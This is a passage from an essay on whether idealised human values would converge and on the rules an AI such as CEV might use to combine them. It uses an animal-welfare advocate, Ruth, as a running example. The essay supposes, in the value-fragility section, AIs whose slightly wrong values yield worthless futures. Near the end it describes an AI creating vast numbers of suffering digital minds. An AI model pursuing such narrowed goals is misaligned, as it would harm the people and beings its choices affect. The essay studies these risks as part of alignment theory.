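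Real people are far more alike than Ruth and Caligula. Street says that human beings have similar reasons to the extent that they happen to share evaluative starting points and circumstances. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's claims about human biology, so someone could accept both and predict a great deal of agreement. That prediction would depend on how similar people are to begin with and on whether idealisation shrinks or enlarges their differences.

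Under the rule used earlier for Ruth's reflection, people move further towards the side they already favour, so two people with similar starting values can end up far apart. If Ruth starts at 0.55 in her support for helping wild animals and Tom starts at 0.45, she ends near 1 and he ends near 0. A campaigner who starts at 0.95 is much further from Ruth than Tom is, but ends up in the same place as her. Under a different rule, everyone might drift towards the middle. The argument from shared biology gives no reason to expect one rule rather than the other.

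### Small differences under extreme optimisation

Even if idealisation removes most disagreement, the small differences in values that remain might matter enormously. Carlsmith explains why in *An even deeper atheism*, using an argument that people worried about AI had developed for another purpose.

The argument begins with Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile. He thinks a very powerful AI that had almost all human values but lacked an important one could create a future with almost nothing of worth. An AI without any equivalent of boredom might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. An AI that did not value contact with reality might give people the feeling of discovery or love without any real discovery or love.

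The usual explanation for why a small error would have such a large effect is *extremal Goodhart*, the claim that two goals which agree in ordinary cases can diverge when someone pursues either of them to the extreme. A powerful optimiser searches a much larger range of possibilities than anyone has examined before, and the two goals may be unrelated across most of that range. The best possible world by one goal may then be no better than a random world by the other.

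Two people can agree on how to spend a small amount of resources and disagree on how to spend a large amount, without either of them changing their values. In one example, both give 10 points to each unit spent on health, up to 10 units, and nothing for health spending beyond that. The first also gives 1 point to each unit spent on producing bliss, and the second gives 1 point to each unit spent on satisfying people's preferences. With 10 units to spend, both would put everything into health and score the result at 100. With a million units, the first would spend the remaining 999,990 on bliss and score the result at 1,000,090. The second would still score it at 100, about 0.01% of the score he would give if those units went to satisfying preferences.

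Carlsmith then observes that the argument, as people usually state it, is not limited to AIs and sets no threshold below which a difference in values stops mattering. Humans differ in their values too. Some of his own friends would be happy with endless repetition of the best experience, or with a life inside an experience machine (a device that gives people whatever experiences they want). If they would still think so on reflection, their ideal futures are close to worthless by Yudkowsky's standard. Carlsmith calls such people "paperclippers" relative to Yudkowsky, after imaginary AIs like Clippy.

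He illustrates the divergence with the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison to the San Francisco Bay Area's train map. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, all the lines follow the same route, so it doesn't matter which one a passenger takes. After that, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Similarly, a utilitarian, a religious believer and someone who follows strict moral rules all agree that giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad. Alexander suggests that if each followed their theory to the end, the utilitarian would fill the universe with rats on heroin, the believer would have everyone sing hymns in giant cubes of semiprecious stone, and the rule-follower would become a libertarian.

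Carlsmith's own example is closer to Ruth's situation. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, minus suffering, while negative utilitarians want only to reduce suffering. They often have similar backgrounds and habits of thought, and read the same blogs. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would empty it. Ruth could easily have a close ally who disagrees with her in this way. They could spend thirty years closing farms together before learning that they disagree about whether there should be any deer at all.

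Having people reflect before acting on such theories would not help much. Yudkowsky himself argues that failed predictions correct false beliefs, but that nothing comparable corrects a choice of goals. He and his colleague Nate Soares expect the first powerful AIs to have conflicting drives that reflection could resolve in many different ways. Carlsmith replies that the same is true of people. Even classical utilitarians might split on reflection into groups with slightly different ideas of the best pleasure, and each group might see the universes the others wanted as a waste.

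If Ruth followed the argument without limit, she could trust only her present self, because by next year she will have read more books and her values will be slightly different.

Carlsmith says the assumptions push towards this conclusion, but he does not endorse it. He thinks many humans with that much power would produce something far better than paperclips, because they would not kill everyone and would make the future a pleasant place to live. He also doubts that "what would this person do as an all-powerful dictator?" is a good question to ask about anybody. People have never shared a single set of values. They can live together partly because checks on power keep them from having to find out what anyone would do without those checks.

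There are good reasons to stop where he does. Katja Grace, whom Carlsmith quotes, points out that someone could call human faces "fragile" because a face without a nose does not look like one. But when a computer learns to imitate faces, it very rarely leaves out the nose. Yudkowsky's examples also remove a whole component of human values, such as boredom, and two humans like Tom and Ruth may seldom differ in that way.

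A reader of Carlsmith's essay objects that if it is bad for Ruth whenever powerful beings with different values come into existence, then ordinary population growth is bad for her too, even though more people usually means more trade and invention. The objection is fair about ordinary life, where nobody can reshape whole galaxies to suit their values, but it is weaker against Carlsmith's case, in which one agent's values decide everything.

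The argument also depends on what a person thinks of a random universe. Someone who wants art and friendship will find almost nothing to like in one, but someone who cares only about preventing suffering should mind it much less, because most arrangements of matter do not suffer. If Ruth thought this way, she could tolerate a universe of paperclips and would worry mainly about Tom, because the pigs he wants in the future could suffer.

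### Values that people can satisfy together

People with different values can often all get what they want. Suppose everyone wants a warm house for themselves and doesn't care whether anyone else has one. Each of them would make a terrible dictator by the others' standards, but they would all happily support an AI that built a warm house for everyone. In a rich enough world, they would lose almost nothing even though their values never converge.

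How much a person loses by splitting resources with someone who has different values depends on how quickly her satisfaction levels off. Suppose the AI divides a million units of resources equally between two people who want to use them in different ways. Someone who values every unit equally gets 50% of the satisfaction she would get from the full million. If her satisfaction rises with the square root of her resources, she gets 71%. If it rises with the logarithm (of one plus the number of units), she gets 95%, and if she needs only a thousand units, she loses nothing. The calculation that made two people's values look hopelessly opposed assumed that both wanted more bliss, or more satisfied preferences, without limit.

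Many human wants, such as the desire for food, do seem to level off. But Carlsmith calls it a convenient empirical hypothesis that selfish and local concerns would fade in this way and leave people's more impartial values to guide their choices. He also asks why, if levelling off solves the problem between humans, people couldn't design an AI whose values level off too.

Forethought also points out that even very rich people may not spend most of their money on others. As people become richer, they satisfy the wants that level off and spend what remains on those that don't. Concern for others levels off more slowly than a taste for dinners, so the best-known version of this argument predicts that very rich people will spend mostly on others. But some other wants never level off either, such as a collector's wish to own ever more galaxies, or a wish to have more shrines to oneself than a rival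 has. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires have about $16 trillion, which could earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. As Forethought says, this is only weak evidence about a far richer world, but it doesn't suggest that people become mostly generous once they have enough.

The wants that are easiest to satisfy together may therefore have little influence on how people use most of the universe. Other people would give up very little by ending factory farming once they had good substitutes for meat, so they could end it for Ruth's sake without sharing her concern. But if she also wants nobody ever to create a suffering animal anywhere, she needs them to agree with her, or at least not to want the opposite.

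### What reflection has done so far

No one has idealised a population, so the closest available evidence comes from people who have already thought hard about ethics. David Bourget and David Chalmers ran the PhilPapers surveys, which asked professional philosophers about standard philosophical questions. In 2009, they invited 1,972 faculty members at 99 leading departments, and 931 answered. In 2020, they invited 7,685 philosophers, and 1,785 answered. The table shows the share who accepted or leaned towards each general theory of ethics.

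| Theory | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology (some acts are wrong even if they have better results) | 26% | 32% |
| Consequentialism (only results matter) | 24% | 31% |
| Virtue ethics (good character comes first) | 18% | 37% |

In 2009, another 32% chose some other answer. The surveys handled such answers differently, so the table's figures can't be compared to find a trend. But no theory had a majority in either year, after well over a century of debate.

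Philosophers agree more about particular cases. In 2020, 82% thought first-trimester abortion was permissible in ordinary circumstances, 75% thought capital punishment was impermissible, and 77% would not enter an experience machine. They were divided about Ruth's subject, eating animals. About half (48%) thought it was permissible to eat meat in ordinary circumstances, 27% accepted eating animal products but not meat, and 18% accepted neither.

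This pattern resembles Alexander's train map, because philosophers agree on many familiar cases but disagree about the theories people would use for unfamiliar ones. It is weak evidence about idealisation, though, because philosophers have limited time and information and build careers on disagreeing with each other. Their agreement is also hard to interpret, since most of them are educated, secular people from a few rich countries who may have opposed capital punishment before they read any philosophy.

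Comparing philosophers with similar people who have other training helps a little. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust, in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), surveyed American professors about several moral questions. Of those who specialised in ethics, 60% said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors in other fields. Ruth will like these figures, although people who already worried about animals may have been more likely to study ethics. The ethicists' reported behaviour is less encouraging for her, since 37% of them said they had eaten mammal meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of the other philosophers and 45% of the rest. An AI that idealised the ethicists' values would get different results depending on whether it relied on their moral judgements or their eating habits.

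To avoid the problem of who chooses to study ethics, Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer, in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), randomly assigned 1,143 students in four large philosophy classes to read about and discuss the ethics of either eating meat or charitable giving. Afterwards, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. Meat purchases on campus also fell from 52% to 45% of meals in the meat group, but stayed at 52% in the charity group.

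The class moved students towards Ruth's view, but it did not bring them closer to each other. If 29% of a group hold a view, two students picked at random will differ about it 41% of the time, and this rises to 49% if 43% hold it. We can't tell from one class whether a longer course would have persuaded well over half the students and so reduced disagreement, or stalled once it had persuaded everyone who was open to persuasion.

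Training does not reliably remove the influence of irrelevant factors either. Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), gave moral puzzles to more than 300 philosophers and larger groups of other academics and non-academics. The order of the puzzles affected the philosophers' judgements about as much as everyone else's.

Reasoning ability can push people apart. For *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Dan Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 Americans a table of figures to interpret. Some were told that the figures came from a trial of a skin cream, and others that they showed crime rates in cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream version. On the gun ban version, their skill helped mainly when the correct answer suited their politics, so the most numerate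 liberals and conservatives disagreed more than the least numerate. An AI could prevent this failure by telling everyone the right answer. But the result is a reason for caution about CEV's supposition that people "thought faster", because thinking faster without better motives might only give Tom better arguments for pig farming.

### What further reflection might do

A defender of convergence can reply that all these people have barely started reflecting. Forethought agrees, but draws the opposite conclusion. People may agree today only because nobody has reflected very far. If two people set off from the same spot in directions that differ by only five degrees, they will be less than a metre apart after 10 metres, but about 14 kilometres apart after 100 miles.

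The walking example cannot show that people's idealised values would differ, because it assumes that reflection would not lead people who start with different values to the same conclusions. Smith expects that it would, and so does a realist who thinks that careful thought tends towards the moral truth.

Forethought's other reasons for discounting present agreement are stronger. People with very different ultimate goals still want health, wealth and freedom, because these help with almost any goal. Once everybody has plenty of them, someone who values pleasure and someone who values satisfied preferences will want increasingly different lives. People also agree partly because they are under pressure to. The Mormon Church had long defended polygamy, but gave it up in 1890 under heavy pressure from the US government, after its president reported a revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of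 polygamy. Some of this pressure might disappear if groups needed each other's trade or goodwill less.

Many societies have moved towards democracy and away from slavery. This seems to be better evidence that people's idealised values would agree, but people today judge that history by the values they inherited from it, so they would probably see progress whichever way it had gone. Moorhouse and MacAskill also point out that groups who suffered discrimination often won better treatment by organising, protesting and arguing for themselves. Chickens cannot do this, and humans slaughter about 200 million of them a day. Factory farming did not exist in 1900 but was killing more than 70 billion land animals a year by 2025, so by Ruth's values this period of general moral progress has been a catastrophe.

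The essay's main argument does not depend on history. If there are objective moral truths, they may well be strange and demanding, so people could avoid learning them, or learn them and fail to act on them. If there are none, there is little reason to expect different people to reach exactly the same values through reflection. Even two classical utilitarians who agreed on every principle would have to choose which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer should have them. The essay compares their chance of making the same choice to two people's chance of picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

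This conclusion is about a demanding kind of convergence, in which most people with power come to hold the correct moral view and are moved to act on it. On a subjectivist reading, the correct view is the one you would endorse on reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill also assume that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. Ruth might be satisfied with much less. On the acceptability standard, she needs other people's idealised selves to agree that animals should not live in misery, and they could agree on that even if they disagreed completely about which futures are best. But agreement alone would not reassure her, because people could all converge on indifference to pigs.

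The authors are not pessimistic overall. MacAskill now estimates the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5–10% of what it could be, up from his earlier estimate of under 1%. The authors think the most likely route to a very good future is for some people to converge on the right values and trade with the rest.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, reject convergence as a basis for AI design. They call the idea that rational people would agree under ideal conditions the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", and compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines. Geometers can replace Euclid's axiom and get a different, consistent geometry that suits a sphere better than a flat plane. Leibo and colleagues propose to replace the convergence axiom too, by treating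 disagreement as permanent and asking how people can live together anyway. They point out that societies already manage disagreement with courts, legislatures and habits of compromise. They want many AI systems that follow the norms of different communities, with no single authority over them all.

Leibo and colleagues say that some disagreements persist despite education, information and time to think, and cite research on political and moral attitudes without giving figures. That research supports a prediction about people as they are, but it is weaker evidence about people after the far greater changes that CEV imagines, and they themselves say that convergence should be studied empirically. They also overstate CEV's dependence on the axiom. Yudkowsky's AI acts only where extrapolated volitions agree, so persistent disagreement would leave it with less to do but wouldn't make the procedure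 incoherent. Leibo and colleagues' own proposal has a drawback for Ruth, because an AI that respects local norms will help Tom run his pig farm if his community considers pig farming appropriate.

Two papers from 2026 also do not rely on agreement about final values. *Positive Alignment*, a proposal for AI that supports human flourishing, does not assume that flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint, and plans for many actors with different goals. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* goes further and argues that a superintelligence would not eliminate the plurality of values. On its account, an intelligent agent has many values that respond to different situations and often conflict, and this variety keeps the agent adaptable in an unpredictable world.

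If that is true of idealised people, it weakens both sides of the debate. People with large, untidy collections of values are unlikely to end up with identical ones. But they are also unlikely to pursue a single goal to the extreme, and in Carlsmith's argument it was this extreme pursuit that made small differences so dangerous. For example, idealised Tom might still want a farm, but also want his neighbour to be able to look at it without distress.

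*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) looks for agreement about means instead. It argues that almost any set of goals needs accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules to succeed, and it proposes these as a minimum standard. The standard would hold even if humanity's extrapolated volition approved of some benevolent deception. This kind of agreement is probably the easiest to get, and Ruth has reason to want it because she would like the AI to tell people the truth about pigs. But Tom can accept every part of the standard too, because an AI could meet it while managing his farm.

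## How the rule for combining values decides what each person gets

Suppose idealised Tom still wants to raise pigs, idealised Ruth still wants him to stop, and no further reflection would make them agree. The AI then needs a rule for combining their values, and what each of them gets depends on which rule its builders choose.

Ruth's idealised values rank all the outcomes the AI could bring about. Whatever rule is used to combine people's values, the outcome it produces is one of those, so it cannot rank above the top one. Judged by Ruth's idealised values, an AI that serves everybody can therefore at best match an AI that serves only her.

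This is nearly a tautology, and it doesn't imply that Ruth is selfish. If she cares whether Tom gets some of what he wants, her ranking already includes that, and he may do quite well under her favourite outcome. If she only wanted everyone's wishes to count equally, the combined outcome would be her favourite and she would lose nothing. She may also dislike any one person deciding for eight billion others. Then part of what she wants is for everyone to have had a say, and an AI that took orders only from her could provide this only by running the joint procedure.

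This doesn't mean that Ruth should try to get the AI for herself. Tom could reason the same way, and if they fought over it, she might end up living under his AI. The comparison also relies on her idealised values, which may not be the ones she has now. And if idealised Ruth remained torn about wild animals, her wish to leave them alone could be outweighed by her other values and still prevail among humanity as a whole.

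A person with unusual values should expect to give something up when the AI combines them with everyone else's. How much she gives up can vary greatly depending on the rule the AI uses.

### Three groups and three options

Suppose idealised humanity falls into three groups, and the AI can choose one of three futures. The table shows how much each future is worth to a member of each group. Ruth is in group C.

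| Option | Group A (60%) | Group B (30%) | Group C (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Z | 5 | 6 | 10 |

If the AI holds a majority vote, group A votes for X and wins. If it adds up the values, weighting each group by its size, Y comes first with 6.6 (0.6 × 7 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.1 × 3), ahead of X with 6.0 and Z with 5.8. Suppose instead that life today is worth 4 to everyone, and the AI may change things only if every group gains. X would leave B and C worse off, and Y would leave C worse off, so only Z qualifies. With the same values, Ruth's group, C, gets 0 under the majority vote, 3 under the weighted sum and 10 under the rule that every group must gain.

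A majority vote gives every person the same influence and doesn't require anyone to measure feelings. A weighted sum takes account of how much people care. Requiring everyone to gain protects people from a majority that would sacrifice them, and of the three rules it is the closest to CEV's principle that blocking agreement should be easier than creating it.

The last rule's outcome depends heavily on the *disagreement point*, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails. Group C did well because its members had 4 to fall back on and would not accept 3. Suppose instead that life today is worth 8 to group A and 1 to each of the other groups. Group A will then accept only X, which the other groups will reject, so nothing changes. In this case, a rule that seems to protect the weak protects the people who were already comfortable. Ruth has particular reason to worry about this because the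 world today contains factory farms. If today's world is the disagreement point, people who would miss cheap pork can refuse to close the farms until somebody compensates them.

If today's world is worth only 2 to everyone, both Y and Z are improvements, and the AI needs a rule to choose between them. A standard rule from the mathematician John Nash is to multiply the parties' gains and choose the option with the largest product. If each group is one party, Y scores 5 × 5 × 1 = 25 and Z scores 3 × 4 × 8 = 96, so Z wins. But if each person is a party, group A's gain appears in the product six times as often as group C's, and Y wins. So even after everyone agrees on the formula and the disagreement point, Ruth's share depends on whether the AI treats groups or individuals as the parties.

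### What Arrow and Harsanyi proved

The builders may have no best rule to find, because the economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that a large class of rules contains none. A review of his book, reprinted in *Selected Mathematical Reviews* (2022), describes his problem as deriving a single "social ordering" from individual people's rankings of the available options.

Majority voting can fail to rank the options. Suppose three equally large groups disagree about whether to leave wild animals alone, treat their diseases, or stop them breeding. The first group most wants to leave them alone and would most hate to stop them breeding. The second most wants to treat their diseases and thinks leaving them alone is the worst option. The third most wants to stop them breeding and thinks treating them is the worst option, because it only produces more animals to suffer later. Two thirds of people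 then prefer leaving the animals alone to treating them, two thirds prefer treating them to stopping them breeding, and two thirds prefer stopping them breeding to leaving them alone. If the AI compares two options and then compares the winner with the third, whichever option it leaves until last will win.

A points system avoids such cycles, but removing a losing option can change which option wins. Suppose each person's first choice gets two points and their second choice gets one. In a population of 100 divided into groups A, B and C as before, Y gets 130 points, X gets 120 and Z gets 50. The AI then discovers that Z is physically impossible and removes it. With two options left and one point for a first choice, X beats Y by 60 to 40, even though nobody has changed their mind about X and Y.

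Arrow proved that every rule of this kind has some such defect. If there are at least three options, no rule can turn every possible set of rankings into a consistent social ordering while also respecting unanimous preferences, ignoring irrelevant options and denying any one person the power to dictate the result. Some rules may still be better than others, and a rule's defect won't necessarily show up in every case. But the builders can't claim that mathematics settled the choice of rule and that they therefore favoured nobody.

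The theorem applies to rules that use only people's rankings, but an AI might also know how strongly people hold their preferences. Another economist, John Harsanyi, showed in 1955 how such an AI would have to combine people's values under two assumptions. The first is that everyone's preferences, including their preferences between gambles, are consistent in the way that standard decision theory requires, and that the AI's are too. The second is that the AI is indifferent between two options whenever everyone is, and prefers one to the other whenever someone prefers it and no one prefers the other. The AI must then act as though it were maximising a weighted sum of everyone's values.

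This seems to favour Y. But the theorem does not determine the weights, and almost everything Ruth cares about depends on them. The theorem might also not apply to CEV, because an AI that leaves people alone where they disagree doesn't rank every option.

### Comparing how much people care

The table assumes that a point means the same amount to a member of A as to a member of C. Nothing in people's choices could confirm this. If someone multiplied all of group C's numbers by three, the new numbers would describe the same people making the same choices. Yet Z wins the weighted sum if C's points count for a little over twice as much as the table assumes, and X wins if A's count for more than a third extra. A superintelligence could measure people's brains in as much detail as it liked, but somebody would still have to decide which measurement shows how much a person cares. (Training a model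 on many people's ratings involves a version of the same choice.)

Philosophers who study moral uncertainty, where one person is unsure which moral theory is true, have a similar problem because different theories do not share a scale. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) discusses the possible solution of treating every theory's best option as equally good and every theory's worst as equally bad. Applied to people, this puts everyone's preferences on a scale from 0 to 1, which sounds fair because nobody can gain influence by having more intense feelings. But in the three-group example, X then wins with 0.60, against 0.57 for Y and 0.36 for Z. Group A would be fairly content with any of the options, since even its worst is worth 5, yet stretching its scale to match the others' doubles the importance of its mild preferences relative to group C's.

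Newberry and Ord report that earlier work found it more promising to equalise the variance of each theory's scores. If the three options count equally in calculating the variance, X still wins. Conventions like these favour people who would be reasonably happy whatever happened. If Ruth thinks factory farming is a catastrophe and Tom merely prefers bacon to beans, they would hurt Ruth, because the AI would treat the two feelings as equally strong.

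Leaving the scale uncapped would help Ruth against Tom, but it would also help anyone with more extreme views than hers. Newberry and Ord imagine a theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a human being. That theory could dominate the decisions of someone who maximises expected moral value, even if she thinks it is almost certainly false. Similarly, a few people who held this view could decide what everyone else may do with their gardens. Everyone, including Ruth, would like a convention that counts the intensity of their own views but not that of more extreme ones.

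### A parliament of idealised people

Arbital suggests a way for the strength of people's feelings to matter without anyone having to compare them. Bostrom (2009) first described the idea in *Moral uncertainty*. He and the philosopher Toby Ord had developed it for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. Such a person imagines that each theory sends delegates to a parliament in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to be true. The delegates bargain and then vote, and she does what they decide. In the version for CEV, the delegates represent people instead of theories.

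In an ordinary parliament, a party with 51% of the seats could ignore everyone else. Bostrom prevents this by having the delegates believe the vote is a lottery, in which an option with 10% of the votes has a 10% chance of winning. The parliament actually always adopts the option with the most votes, but because the delegates think every vote changes the odds, even a large party has reason to make offers to a small one.

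Newberry and Ord apply the model to Kira's choice of dinner. She gives 40% credence to the view that only human welfare matters, under which pork pie is best. She gives 30% to a view on which pigs matter but clams do not, under which linguine with clams is best, and 10% to a view on which all animals matter, under which lentil curry is best. The last 20% goes to a rule against ever eating pork. The pie is best according to her most probable theory, and the linguine is the dish most likely to be permissible. But they think the parliament would probably choose the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it, even though it is the favourite of few.

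A small party has the best chance of winning when there are several decisions to trade over. Suppose Ruth's party has 10 of 100 seats and the AI must decide about farms and about distant galaxies. If factory farming ends, her party gains 100 points and the majority loses 1. If the majority gets its way over the galaxies, it gains 10 points and Ruth's party loses 1. Her party offers its votes on the galaxies in return for the majority's votes on farming. The majority thinks the trade will raise its chance of getting its way over the galaxies from 90% to 100%, a gain of 1 point, and its chance of losing on farming from 10% to 100%, a loss of 0.9 points. It accepts, and factory farming ends, which is what Ruth's party most wanted.

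The terms of this deal depend on how much the majority would lose if factory farming ended, not on how much Ruth cares. If ending it were worth a million points to her, she would be willing to give up everything else, but she would still have only ten votes to offer on the galaxies. If the majority would lose 2 points, her party could get about 49 of its 90 votes and, with its own ten, would still win. If the majority would lose 3, her party could get only about 33, for a total of 43. Its delegates would believe they had secured a 43% chance of ending factory farming, but the parliament would vote to keep it. Arbital concedes that a parliament might also fail to stop a selfish 90% from hurting artificial people.

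The parliament helps less when there is only one decision. In the three-group example, each group would initially vote for its favourite, so the delegates would expect a 60% chance of X, a 30% chance of Y and a 10% chance of Z. That lottery is worth 8.6 to group A, 2.7 to B and 1.9 to C. No other mixture of the three options would make all the groups better off, so they have no compromise to agree on. X wins with 60 votes, and Ruth's group gets nothing. But the delegates may propose new options. If someone thought of a future worth 9, 4 and 3 to the three groups, every delegate would have reason to support it.

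The parliament has the advantage of never comparing one group's points with another's. Suppose two equal groups must choose between their two favourite options, each worth 10 to one group and 1 to the other, and a compromise worth 6 to both. A lottery with equal chances of either favourite is worth an average of 5.5 to each group, so both accept the compromise. A weighted sum would also choose the compromise, unless it counted one group's points double, in which case it would choose that group's favourite.

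Newberry and Ord acknowledge a serious weakness in the parliament, which is that its choices can go round in a circle if it decides one question at a time, as with the wild animals. Deciding everything at once avoids this but is far too complicated for a person to work out, though a superintelligence might manage it. The secrecy could be a bigger problem for CEV. The builders would have to keep the delegates from learning that the vote isn't really a lottery, but CEV consults the people those delegates bargain for as they would be if they knew everything the AI knew, including that fact.

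### Bargaining with people who want others to suffer

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Thomas Cederborg objects that the lottery that helps Ruth's party would also help much worse people. He supposes that a tiny number of fanatics consider everyone else a heretic and sincerely want the AI to hurt heretics as much as it can. He also assumes that the AI has extrapolated the fanatics correctly.

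Yudkowsky accepted the point in a note added to Arbital's page in 2023, which includes a simple calculation. The disagreement point is a randomly chosen dictator, because that is what the delegates expect if they all vote for what they want. Suppose 1% of people would create hell for everybody else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. With an empty universe at 0 and heaven at 1, the other 99% expect

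0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01

Although 99% of the population agree completely about what they want, the bargain starts from a point at which they expect an outcome worse than nothing. They would therefore rather accept an empty universe than take their chances.

Even if fanatics made up less than 1% of the population, the expected value for everyone else could be negative. If hell is h times as bad as heaven is good, this happens once the fanatics' share exceeds 1/(h + 1). If h is a million, about 8,000 fanatics in a population of eight billion would be enough.

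The fanatics could also demand something worse than emptiness. Cederborg supposes that they would give up a small chance of the maximum punishment in exchange for a near certainty of a lesser one. If heaven is worth 1, the maximum punishment is worth −10,000, and the fanatics are 1% of the population, everyone else has an expected value of −99.01. Everyone else would then do better to vote for a guaranteed hell worth −99, which is almost as bad as the one in Yudkowsky's example. The lesser punishment can be arbitrarily terrible, as long as the AI could devise something far worse.

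None of this would happen if the delegates knew how the parliament really counts votes, because the fanatics would lose. But then, as Cederborg points out, a narrow majority could do whatever it wanted to everyone else, and Bostrom introduced the lottery to prevent that. Newberry and Ord prefer not to call their method "random dictator", since the delegates bargain before they vote. That distinction is fair when the delegates can find a good compromise, but it doesn't help against fanatics, because the others bargain to avoid a random dictator.

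In his note, Yudkowsky calls this more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator. He adds that anyone who couldn't reliably spot the problem, possibly including himself, isn't smart enough to implement CEV. An alternative is to start from the world as it is and require that everyone gain. The fanatics could then veto any improvement in the lives of heretics, but they could not threaten anything worse than today's world. That is much less frightening, but it would be a poor use of a superintelligence, and people who want to keep factory farms could veto ending them.

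Cederborg's own remedy is for the AI to ignore any preference about a person unless it expresses concern for that person's well-being or that person would approve of the AI taking it into account. This rule would protect everyone. The fanatics would lose their threat because no heretic would approve of the AI counting the fanatics' preferences.

This rule works well against torture, but ordinary conflicts are harder to settle. Ruth wants Tom to stop raising pigs. If her preference is about Tom, he can have the AI ignore it, because it hardly expresses concern for his well-being. If it is about the pigs, it counts in full. Tom's wish to slaughter the pigs also counts, because the rule protects only individuals whose volitions the AI extrapolates, which excludes pigs.

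Cederborg concludes more broadly that nobody should want an AI that does what a group wants, however its builders define the group. Any such AI adopts preferences about Steve, and billions of other people decide which ones. Cederborg is right that Steve's own vote would make almost no difference, but whether this puts Steve in great danger depends on the rule and on what other people want. 8,000 fanatics could threaten him under the lottery, but they would need to persuade half the world under a majority vote.

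### Who counts

Any combination rule also needs a list of the people whose values it combines. The builders can't leave the list entirely to a vote, because they would first have to decide who could vote.

Small changes to the list can change the result. In the three-group example, if group C grew from 10 members to 22 and the others stayed the same size, Z would win the weighted sum. A group could grow slowly by having children, but copying might be faster. Suppose a rich man who agrees with Tom scans his brain into a computer and makes a trillion copies of himself before the AI starts counting. If every copy counts as a person, the other eight billion people together have about 0.8% of the influence.

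It is hard to write a rule that stops someone from copying himself to gain influence. The builders could count identical copies only once, but he could give each copy a slightly different memory. They could reduce the weight of minds that closely resemble others, but then ordinary people would lose influence to eccentrics. Counting only people who were alive before copying became possible would stop him, but any cut-off date favours the families and nations that had grown fastest by then. Counting only the living also rewards someone who kills his opponents shortly before the count.

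Counting schools of thought instead of people creates the opposite problem. Newberry and Ord describe someone who is 90% sure that some form of utilitarianism is true but divides her confidence equally among ten versions of it. If she follows the theory she finds most likely, she will act on egoism, because she gives it 10% and each version of utilitarianism only 9%. Similarly, a movement split into many factions would lose to a smaller, united one. Ruth would therefore have reason to hide her disagreements with her allies.

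Arbital counts small children, uncontacted tribes and any frozen patients doctors could revive as living humans, even though none of them can affect whether anyone builds the AI. It would be unkind to ignore them, and they will have to live in the resulting future. The dead have no votes of their own. Arbital acknowledges that their extrapolated volitions would be less alien than those of animals, and that some of them contributed to the science behind the AI. But they cannot object, and the living can still choose to include them. Arbital also describes "people who are still alive" as a simple boundary that everyone could settle on without much negotiation.

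A commenter on the page doubts that equal weight for living people is so obvious a choice, and imagines several people with different proposals. Carol, who is rich, would weight people by their present influence. Dennis, who is old-fashioned, would count everyone who has ever lived. Evelyn, who has many children, would give weight to future generations. Someone else would count every creature whose volition the AI could plausibly extrapolate. Some of these proposals would suit the people who make them. The commenter also notes that equal weight would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved, so it may not be the natural way to avoid a conflict.

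Ruth's allies would probably want to count animals. In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret proposes *Sentientist CEV*, which would act on what all present and future sentient beings would agree they want after idealisation. Moret compares ordinary CEV to a version that extrapolates only the values of men, or only those of the chief executive of the company that builds the AI. Idealised men might care about women as much as about themselves, but no woman should have to rely on that. Animals have even less reason to rely on idealised humans, given how badly humans treat them now for small pleasures.

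Moret is especially worried about suffering on an astronomical scale. People who love nature might spread wild animals to other planets, and an AI might run vast numbers of digital minds that can suffer, either as simulations or as parts of its own software. Such victims would be easier to create and keep than human ones, because copying a digital mind could take very few resources and wild animals breed without help. It is also harder to tell whether they are suffering. Under ordinary CEV, only the concern of idealised humans would protect these beings, whereas Moret's proposal would count their own wishes as soon as they existed.

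If every animal had the same weight as a person, humans would be a small minority. Ruth would lose almost all her influence but would probably get much more of what she values, because pigs and chickens would presumably not vote for factory farms. The outcome for wild animals is less clear, since extrapolated lions, for instance, might want to go on hunting. Moret argues that the wish to escape intense suffering is probably the strongest any sentient being can have, so the wishes of the prey would outweigh those of the predators. This may well be true, but it depends on comparing how much different creatures care, which is already difficult between Ruth and Tom.

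Moret also doubts whether anyone should try to build Sentientist CEV. An AI that valued digital minds but misjudged when they were suffering might create enormous numbers of miserable ones, whereas an AI that ignored them might create fewer. Pushing for the proposal could also provoke a backlash from people who prefer ordinary CEV and leave animals worse off.

Future beings raise a further difficulty, because the AI's decisions affect which of them will exist. Suppose the builders tell it to satisfy everyone who will exist after it acts. It could create a vast number of digital minds that want something trivial, give them what they want, and ignore everybody else. Moret proposes counting only the beings who exist at each moment and adding new ones as they come into existence. Those already counted would know that any minds they created would soon have a say, so they would be careful about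 which ones to create.

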